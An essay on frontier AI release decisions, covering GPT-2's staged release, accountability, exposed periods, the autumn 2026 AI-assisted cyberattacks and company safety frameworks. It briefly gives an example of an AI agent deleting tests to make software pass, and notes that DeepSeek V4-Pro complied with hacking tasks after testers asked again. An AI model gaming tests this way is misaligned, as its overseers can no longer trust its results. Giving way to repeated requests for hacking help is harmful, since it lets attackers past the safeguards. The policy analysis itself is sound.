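# Releasing powerful private AI systems: society's readiness and who answers for the decision

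## What a release decision is, and what it means to answer for one

A release decision is a developer's choice to give people outside the organisation access to an AI model, from a trial with a few vetted testers to a file that anyone can download. The decisions with the widest consequences concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Private companies build most of them and largely decide for themselves when the public gets them. If a company decides badly, much of the harm falls on people who had no say. People therefore argue about whether society has time to prepare for what each new model can do, and about who, if anyone, can make the company answer for its choice.

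Both arguments go back at least to February 2019, when the laboratory OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2, partly to give other people time to prepare for it. No developer had justified a prominent release decision that way before.

### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 writes text by predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what a model writes. Given an opening line, it could continue for several coherent paragraphs, but only about half the time even on subjects its training text covered well. AI researchers customarily published their models with their papers. OpenAI published the paper and a version about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full weights. In *Better language models and their implications*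 (2019), OpenAI said it did so for fear of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake posts, and spam and phishing.

OpenAI admitted in the same post that other researchers could rebuild the model, and it was only hoping to gain time. In May 2019 it replaced the refusal with what it called staged release, in which it would put out a small version, watch what people did with it, and then decide about the next. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with partners working, in its words, "to improve societal preparedness". In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) looked back over the nine months and hoped the public had used them to adapt to a world in which it was "prudent to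 mistrust everything they read a little more".

OpenAI had motives besides preparedness. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI who described the decision as partly symbolic, a way to start changing publication habits before the stakes were high. Staff also expected Google to publish something similar soon and wanted to frame the discussion first.

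Others caught up before the timetable ran out. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them cooperated. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that its makers could study how to detect it. They kept the largest version off the open internet until September, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after little more than a web search on the name. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, put some 200 hours into a copy, with free computing from Google, and announced that he would publish it. OpenAI's staff talked to him and did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did, by arguing that the model itself was close to harmless but the habit of caution was worth protecting. (The copy turned out weaker than the original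 anyway.)

Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, did publish the weights of a full-size copy in August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. The substitute training data they assembled was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September 2019. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded a comparable model.

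OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but nobody writing code for it. When it released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown, however, that GPT-2 could write propaganda for four ideologies after further training on extremist texts. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024), who had co-written the 2019 post, concluded that every misuse it listed had since happened. Most had involved much better systems released far later, and the effects so far had been smaller than he had feared. The most disruptive use he could point to was low-grade text written to make money online, which the post had not listed.

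That verdict dates from 2024 and concerns the writing of text, so it is weak evidence about later models with other abilities. But it is evidence against the idea that the delay protected anyone. Anybody could download the full weights from November 2019, and the feared wave did not follow then either. Clark suspects that withholding the model provoked people to copy it, and the copiers' accounts partly support him. Leahy told Shevlane that secrecy made the project more enticing, and the Brown group wanted to show how easy replication was. Falling costs would have ended the delay in any case. Clark roughly estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024.

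### What a developer can still take back

"Released" and "not released" are poor descriptions of what happened to GPT-2, and they fit later models worse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. Its examples come from 2018 to 2022, but the scale still works with two adjustments. Staged release is a timetable, since each stage has to take one of the other forms. A developer can also limit any form short of fully open to users it has vetted. This is restricted access, which Anthropic chose in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview.

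| Form | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use (fully closed) | Nothing, or an announcement | Change or delete the model without cutting off any outside user |
| Restricted access on the developer's servers | Use by vetted people | Revoke a user's access, though it may miss shared logins and screens |
| Hosted access | A website or chat window | Filter, alter, limit or withdraw the service |
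| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with further training | Track activity, cap the rate of use, block users, withdraw the service |
| Open weights (downloadable) | A copy to run and alter | Nothing to copies already taken |
| Fully open | The weights plus training data and code | Nothing to copies already taken, and others can rebuild the model |

The big step in the table is from the API to open weights, because a developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own machines. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible responses into five kinds: restrict particular users, cap how often people can use the model, remove or filter capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company discovers that customers have built harmful automated agents on its model. It cuts the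 number of requests per hour for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and spends the next months tracing the culprits. The paper calls these restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. OpenAI could postpone the next stage of GPT-2's release, but it could not recall the models it had already released, because people had been able to download them at every stage.

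Developers also have less control over a hosted model in practice than in theory. Customers come to depend on the model, and a company that withdraws it loses business to competitors, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to secure the right to restrict access in their contracts before they need it. The weights can leak too, as those of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion did 12 days after the company first offered it as a hosted service.

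A model can also be available to people who lack the means to use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least $200,000 worth of processors, while a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. A simple chat window puts even a closed model within reach of people with no technical skill. Clark noticed that misuse grew when the tools became easy to use, some time after the underlying models existed. So although the form of release determines what the developer can take back, how many people can do harm in the meantime depends a good deal on cost and convenience.

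### Accountability and the four questions

OpenAI explained its GPT-2 decision at length, promised to discuss it again in six months, and did so. Whether that amounts to accountability depends on the definition, and the most useful one comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted a test strict enough to show when accountability was missing in the institutions of the European Union. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

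Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that is often called accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public beforehand is not enough either, because nobody has to justify anything or submit to a judgement. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because without that possibility the actor is merely providing information. Consequences can include fines and prison, but also a ruined reputation or a veto that blocks the decision. The forum need not have given the actor its power (courts usually have not), so the definition applies to private companies as well as public bodies.

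By this test, OpenAI was transparent in 2019 but only weakly accountable. Its staff gave their reasons to researchers and the press, and testified in Congress. Critics judged the company, often harshly, and its reputation was at stake. But OpenAI set its own timetable and chose the four research partners that would study the full model, on terms it negotiated with them, and none of these audiences had the job of approving or refusing the release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a partial remedy, a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access, so that outside examiners need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

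Four questions bring out such differences in any scheme for governing release:

- Who answers?
- To whom?
- Before release or after it?
- With what consequence?

Bovens asks the first two questions himself, and also asks what the account is about and why the actor feels bound to give it. For a release, the subject of the account is already fixed, and timing matters more than it does for most official conduct because some releases cannot be undone. Bovens treats accountability as mainly retrospective, but he allows for ministers who must defend a negotiating position to parliament before they negotiate, and who may have to change it. A developer who had to justify a release in advance to someone able to stop it would be in the same situation.

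The questions also help distinguish arrangements that people tend to confuse. A safety framework is a developer's own published rules on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards before anyone uses or receives a model. The company is the one that answers, but a framework alone does not establish to whom, or what happens if the company breaks its rules. In pre-release testing, someone examines the model for dangerous abilities or faults, whereas in an audit an outsider examines the developer to see whether the controls it describes exist and work. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and public auditors can expose mismanagement but usually cannot enforce a remedy, and must rely on a parliament to apply pressure. AI testers and auditors likewise need someone with the power to act on the faults they find.

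It is hard to determine who should answer for a release because of what Bovens calls "the problem of many hands," in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell whom to blame. An AI model may pass from its developer to a hosting company, to a business that builds a product on it, and then to a user. Researchers in natural language processing disagree about whether professionals should be ethically responsible for the later misuse of a system they had released. About half thought so in a survey that Solaiman cites.

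### Three kinds of harm, and readiness for them

How much blame the developer deserves depends partly on the source of the harm. In deliberate misuse, a person uses the system to cause harm on purpose. For example, when Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, pranksters fed it offensive phrases until it repeated them, and Microsoft took it down. The users intended this result, though to a passer-by the chatbot seemed to have gone wrong by itself.

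Accidental misuse is harm that users cause without intending to. One early application of GPT-2 was a system that answered medical questions. Its author offered it only as a proof of concept, so a patient who changed a dose on its advice would have misused it accidentally.

The third kind is a system's own misbehaviour, where it does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. For example, a programmer might tell an AI agent to make software pass its tests, and the agent might delete the tests.

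Each of these needs different precautions. Blocking suspicious accounts may stop a fraudster, but it does not protect the trusting patient, who needs a clear warning or a refusal. Vetting users does not help when the fault lies in the model. A model that misbehaves can also do damage without being released, while only its developer is using it.

Societal readiness is how well institutions, infrastructure and the public can prevent, withstand and repair the harm that a given capability could do. Readiness differs by capability, so a country might cope well with machine-written spam but badly with automated attacks on its hospitals' computers. Some capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both protection and attack. The ability to find software flaws, for example, helps owners repair them and intruders exploit them, so the same release can increase both readiness and the threat.

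GPT-2's release is one of the few cases where somebody tried to measure society's readiness. In a Cornell study that OpenAI reported in August 2019, 72 per cent of one group of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time, but the company thought a working system would need 99.9 per cent or better. The difference matters at scale, because a detector that wrongly flagged one genuine post in twenty would flag 50,000 in every million.

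The exposed period is the time between a capability reaching people who may cause harm with it and adequate defences being in place. For machine-written text of GPT-2's quality, it began in August 2019 at the latest, when the Brown students published, rather than on the date OpenAI had picked. No one knows when it ended. OpenAI justified its last step by the lack of visible misuse and by a survey in which readers found the full model barely more credible than the version before it (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). A member of its staff told Shevlane that the copies already in circulation had also influenced the decision. None of these reasons bears on whether the public had become better prepared.

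## How AI capability gets ahead of society's preparation

Anyone who wants to measure an exposed period needs to know when it began and when it ended, and for GPT-2 only the beginning is known. It helps to picture two clocks that start on the day a developer learns that its model can do something dangerous. The arrival clock runs until the capability reaches people who may cause harm with it, and the defence clock runs until adequate defences are in place. The exposed period is the time left on the defence clock when the arrival clock stops:

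exposed period = max(0, day defences are ready − day the capability arrives)

If the defences are ready first, the subtraction gives a negative number and the formula returns zero.

In a hypothetical example, a developer finds that its new model can break into the software that many hospitals use for patient records. The developer plans to release the model in 60 days, but the hospitals need 120 days to fix the security flaws.

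| What people do (invented figures) | Capability arrives | Defences ready | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals start work at release | Day 60 | Day 180 | 120 days |
| Hospitals start on day 0 | Day 60 | Day 120 | 60 days |
| Hospitals start on day 0 and the release waits for them | Day 120 | Day 120 | None |
| The release waits until day 120, but hospitals start only then | Day 120 | Day 240 | 120 days |
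| Hospitals start on day 0 and the release waits, but a rival releases an equal model on day 90 | Day 90 | Day 120 | 30 days |

Starting preparation early halves the time hospitals are exposed, and combining an early start with a later release eliminates it. Delay alone does not shorten the exposed period. If a developer holds its model back for two more months and tells nobody why, the hospitals are still exposed for 120 days, only later. Delay also has limited value if a competitor is close behind, because exposure begins with the first release by anyone.

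Only the developer knows about the capability on day 0, so hospitals cannot start preparing then unless the developer warns them. A developer that has to answer for a release should therefore have to explain whom it told and when, as well as why it chose the release date.

The formula leaves out differences between organizations. A large hospital group might finish preparing in three weeks while a small clinic never does, so each is exposed for a different length of time. The formula also leaves out how much damage occurs during that time, and a week of attacks on a power grid could be worse than a year of spam.

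### What brings the arrival day forward

Any given AI capability quickly gets cheaper, even as the most advanced models get more expensive to train. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, points out that a government can monitor the most advanced models by watching the few organisations with enormous computing clusters, but that a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with an attack, and that level of capability gets cheaper every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

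Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has compared the cost of hacking with different AI models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which models attacked simulated computer networks and tried 70 shorter exercises. At advertised prices, the simpler exercises that both models solved every time cost $12.50 per task with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out about five months later. That is a price drop by a factor of about 45. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, DeepSeek's model got less far than closed models seven months older.

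Cheaper models also need less equipment. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*.

Competition also shortens the time society has to prepare. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners, but by mid-October Epoch AI was ranking it as the strongest open-weight model for cyber work. Some American laboratories were meanwhile slowing their releases because of security risks but,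 as in 2019, their caution did not bind other developers.

An open-weight release matters more than another closed one for when a capability becomes widely available, because nobody can block the model's users. Safeguards trained into the model do not make up for this. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks but complied after the testers asked again a few times. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite an Epoch estimate from 2024, and both Epoch and AISI have published newer ones.

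| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2024, cited by Özcan and colleagues | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability since 2023 | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, tests of models from January to September 2025 | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
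| AISI, tests of models from 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

These figures depend heavily on what counts as catching up. For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the best model overall, open or closed, was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model passes if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled comparisons. When Epoch required an outright higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six. Epoch also thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because companies do not release some of their strongest models. AISI's figure is probably too high, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the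 open models.

For hacking, the estimates of the gap are close enough to make half a year a reasonable working figure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to be level in cyber abilities with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months before it, but well behind the strongest closed models. Epoch's October figure is a little longer than AISI's, but the two used different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap is widening again.

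The lag of six or seven months between closed and open models is an average, however, and capabilities improve in jumps. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps it had seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open models would match them in October or November if they followed the average lag, but AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

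### The adaptation buffer and the Collingridge dilemma

Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers cannot yet do it. Toner offers the idea in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous models out of malicious hands by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepts these as delaying measures but thinks they would fail as a permanent policy, because the number of people and machines to watch keeps growing as costs fall, and the surveillance would become increasingly intrusive.

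Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the date on which a capability becomes widely available, for example by keeping new models closed for some months. Researchers can lengthen it by recognising the danger sooner, so that the buffer starts earlier. To help them do so, Toner recommends trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

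In terms of the two clocks, suppose the buffer lasts B days, the defensive work takes T days, and defenders lose s days before they begin. The exposed period then lasts max(0, s + T − B) days. Losing a day has the same effect on this period as releasing the system a day earlier. With a buffer of 180 days and the invented 120 days of work from the hospital example, defenders can wait up to 60 days and still finish on time. If the work takes a year, they will finish late even if they start immediately.

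Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several threats may also arrive at once. The argument covers only misuse by people, and Toner is much less hopeful that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

The buffer also protects less than estimates of the open-model lag suggest, because those estimates assume that the safeguards on closed models hold until the same capability becomes available without them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models and also getting access to hosted models through illegal resellers. For a reseller's customers, a capability may be available without the developer's safeguards on the day the closed model comes out.

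The difficulty of acting in time is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. OpenAI's 2019 list of feared misuses of GPT-2 similarly missed important harms.

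The adaptation buffer eases the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change. Testers can observe what a closed frontier model does while its developer can still change or withdraw it, so they need not guess as the royal commission did. The second half, that a technology is hard to control by the time its effects are known, becomes more severe. Cars took decades to become indispensable, whereas a developer loses control of open weights on the day it publishes them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and finding mistakes early. For AI, this favours hosted access over open weights for any capability whose effects are still uncertain, at least until testers have examined it thoroughly.

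### What the attacks of autumn 2026 show about readiness

In the autumn of 2026, several governments reported a surge in computer attacks and connected much of it with AI. Their reports are the best available test of how ready society was for one AI capability. However, the governments did not all count the same thing, and some gave no counts.

The NCSC said on 24 November that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says the agency based this on incidents that organisations in several sectors were reporting. The attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of a break-in one after another. Security firms had designed such tools for authorised test attacks on their clients. "A marked rise" is not a number, so nobody can compare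 it with figures from elsewhere.

The impression was also recent. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, had reported that officials saw a surge in the flaws software makers were finding, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The impression and the report may both be right, since attackers using AI do not have to rely on newly found flaws.

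Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, requires companies to report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the website Nippon.com, gives the regulator's total as 2,094 incidents from 1 April to 16 October, including 830 in the first 16 days of October. The total for the whole of the previous financial year was 1,256. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the rate rose from about 10 reports a day in September to about 52 in early October.

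The regulator's figures count reports of unauthorised access by any method and do not separate out those involving AI, though Nippon.com's staff write that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve it. The total is too low because it leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. It may also overstate the number of attacks, because one attack on a shared supplier can expose many companies, each with a breach to report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press story, describes a November attack on a service called KARTE that affected about 2,200 companies. The often repeated figure of 260 million people, twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

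The American evidence includes no total number of attacks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the US administration's new name for AI) is a public notice of 5 December that dates the campaigns to "at least October" and describes how to recognise them. The campaigns' targets include government bodies and police forces around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

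Three governments saw attacks increase or new campaigns begin at about the same time, and two of them identified AI tools in the incidents they handled. This is good evidence that the capability had arrived. It does not show how much AI contributed to the jump in Japan, and it cannot link the rise to any one company's release.

Artex, a free program for automated test attacks that both the FBI and the NCSC singled out, shows how quickly a new capability can reach attackers. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), Artex came out in July and attackers were misusing it by August. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Researchers who searched the internet up to late November found 8,427 control panels for it, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to legitimate testers, but taking the program down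 did not stop its spread. Artex turned AI models that were already available into something a criminal could use without much work, which the models' release dates alone would not have predicted. It is not an AI model, and the attackers still chose the targets.

### Known defences that nobody had applied

The most important finding from Britain's NCSC is that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The typical case, according to Martin, is a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between programs. Such a weakness might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent finds it in minutes.

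"Defences are ready" in the formula must therefore mean that people have put them in place, not merely that someone has invented them. In autumn 2026, thousands of organisations were exposed as soon as it became easy to search for their mistakes, even though the remedies were years old. Counting defences as ready once they had been invented would miss this exposed period. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed vulnerabilities that people had "tolerated for far too long".

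This finding weakens the case for delay as a general remedy. An organisation that ignored standard advice for five years will probably not follow it because a laboratory postpones a model by two months. A specific, dated warning might do more, but the autumn reports contain no test of that. Developers still bear responsibility. They know that many systems are badly maintained, so their release decisions have to account for hospitals and town councils as they are, including the careless ones. At present the duty to explain falls mostly on the victims. In Japan, the breached company must report to the regulator within days.

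"Nearly everything" should not be too reassuring, because the NCSC could describe only the attacks it had seen, and the current tools are noisy and easy to detect. The agency warned that future tools might be built for stealth. If some already are, they are the ones most likely to be missing from its sample. In December it published a follow-up post headed *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose summary warned that progress in frontier models changes "the risk calculus for all organisations".

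### Does slow adoption leave society time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new capability changes little until people build products on it and organisations change the way they work, and that this last step is slow. Their main precedent is electricity, which factory owners had for decades before it made much difference to productivity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In high-stakes fields such as medicine, safety rules and fear of liability slow adoption further. If AI follows the same course, its effects will spread over decades, and institutions will have time to adjust as they did before.

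Some of the evidence from the autumn fits this well. AI brought no new kind of attack, and familiar defences worked where people used them. Defenders also benefited from AI. Martin quotes Horne as saying that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and that AI was speeding up such repairs. Even the attackers took time. Closed models improved sharply in April, the popular tool came out in July, and incidents in Britain rose in September.

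But that delay was five months, not decades. The constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow organisations that have rules to follow and something to lose. A criminal group has no safety regulator, does not have to retrain staff and can tolerate failing at ninety-nine targets out of a hundred. Defenders do face these constraints. David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Slow adoption therefore delays defences, while attackers get the capability early.

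The argument is stronger for accidental misuse than for deliberate misuse. A hospital that takes three years to introduce an AI adviser can use that time to find out where the AI's advice is dangerous, which makes its patients safer. The delay does not protect them from a hacker who uses a similar model to steal their records.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the protection against deliberate misuse to come from outside the model, for instance from email filters and well-maintained software, rather than from slow adoption. They regard efforts to stop models from spreading as fragile. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a related point: controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium. Toner's reasoning is close to this,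 and Toner would also put most of the effort into making society more resilient, but wants developers to hold dangerous capabilities back for a while so that the work can get done. The autumn attacks support such a delay, provided that somebody uses it to prepare, and give little support to the idea that society would have that time anyway.

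## How companies decide to release a model

The largest developers use their own safety frameworks to decide whether to hold a model back while defenders prepare. Several laws now require these companies to publish their frameworks, but the companies still write the frameworks themselves.

### From a test result to a decision

In August 2026 OpenAI publicly applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to an unreleased model called Astra. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. The framework covers three areas of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cyber if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened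 target given only the goal.

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI's staff had a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments, which did not establish that Astra had Critical capabilities. The company decided that being unable to rule them out was enough reason to adopt stricter safeguards.

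OpenAI then began moving work on Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. Automated monitors now read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt it. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but did not say that any of them could stop a release.

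*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) quotes the clauses that govern the remaining steps. The chief executive, Sam Altman, appoints OpenAI leaders to a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. He or someone he designates can approve or reject the recommendation. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

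OpenAI's August post does not name the people who took these steps for Astra. By December, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to the public. The post did at least give defenders notice before the release, although it named no specific systems or flaws that they could start fixing.

### Who can refuse

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and the riskier internal ones. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. The Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards, they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term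 Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission.

If Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the order changes, and the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The extra check is sensible because any developer with a close competitor can make that argument, and it is most tempting when the competitor is about to release something.

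Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels". Once a model reaches one, its developers must write a safety case (an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and a corporate governance body must accept it before general release. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 leaves the decision to senior managers. They must not release a model they rate as high risk until safeguards lower the rating, and they must stop developing a model they rate as critical risk.

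| Company and version | Who decides | Who else can refuse | If a rival moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse the decision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, when the case leans on rivals' risks | Anthropic does not bind itself to its own industry-wide recommendations |
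| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A corporate governance body | Nobody specified | Its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Senior managers | Nobody specified | Only harm that the model would uniquely make possible counts, so an equal rival model can lower the rating |

All four companies leave themselves some room to respond to rivals. OpenAI's conditions are the most specific. To lower its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level, and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The announcement gives outsiders something to check, but OpenAI judges the overall risk itself.

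Anthropic promised more in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023. That version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

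Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Roughly, that means AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, because of what it expected from future models. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as that lead lasts. It will also delay if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that it is containing catastrophic risk. In that case, the delay lasts until Anthropic matches them.

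Neither promise covers the ordinary case, in which several companies are close together and some are less careful than others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the policy, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" a pause in that situation.

### What the wording lets a company do

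Coggins and colleagues examined what OpenAI's framework permits, rather than what it appears to promise. They borrowed a method from the study of how objects shape behaviour. For example, a lock refuses entry to anyone without a key, while a "staff only" sign merely requests that people stay out. They classified each relevant clause by whether it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action by the chief executive, the advisory group or the board's committee. They also compared the risks OpenAI tracks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks in 24 categories.

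They reached three findings:

- OpenAI requests evaluations for a small minority of the risks and demands none. It gives no priority to testing in 21 of the 24 categories.
- OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. The 2025 version dropped the labels "low" and "medium", and OpenAI had earlier released its o1 model after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks.
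- The chief executive can overrule every safety recommendation, and has more latitude if a competitor has already released something dangerous.

The finding about the chief executive is the strongest because it follows directly from the framework's clauses. The finding about demands is partly true by definition. The researchers describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. Many of the missing categories, such as unfair discrimination and environmental harm, are also outside the framework's purpose. OpenAI wrote it for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tests for bias and false statements separately.

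Coggins and colleagues say that Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, citing OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, but OpenAI reorganised it without him that September. The board's oversight is therefore somewhat more independent than they describe. A study of wording also cannot show how often a chief executive overrules the safety staff.

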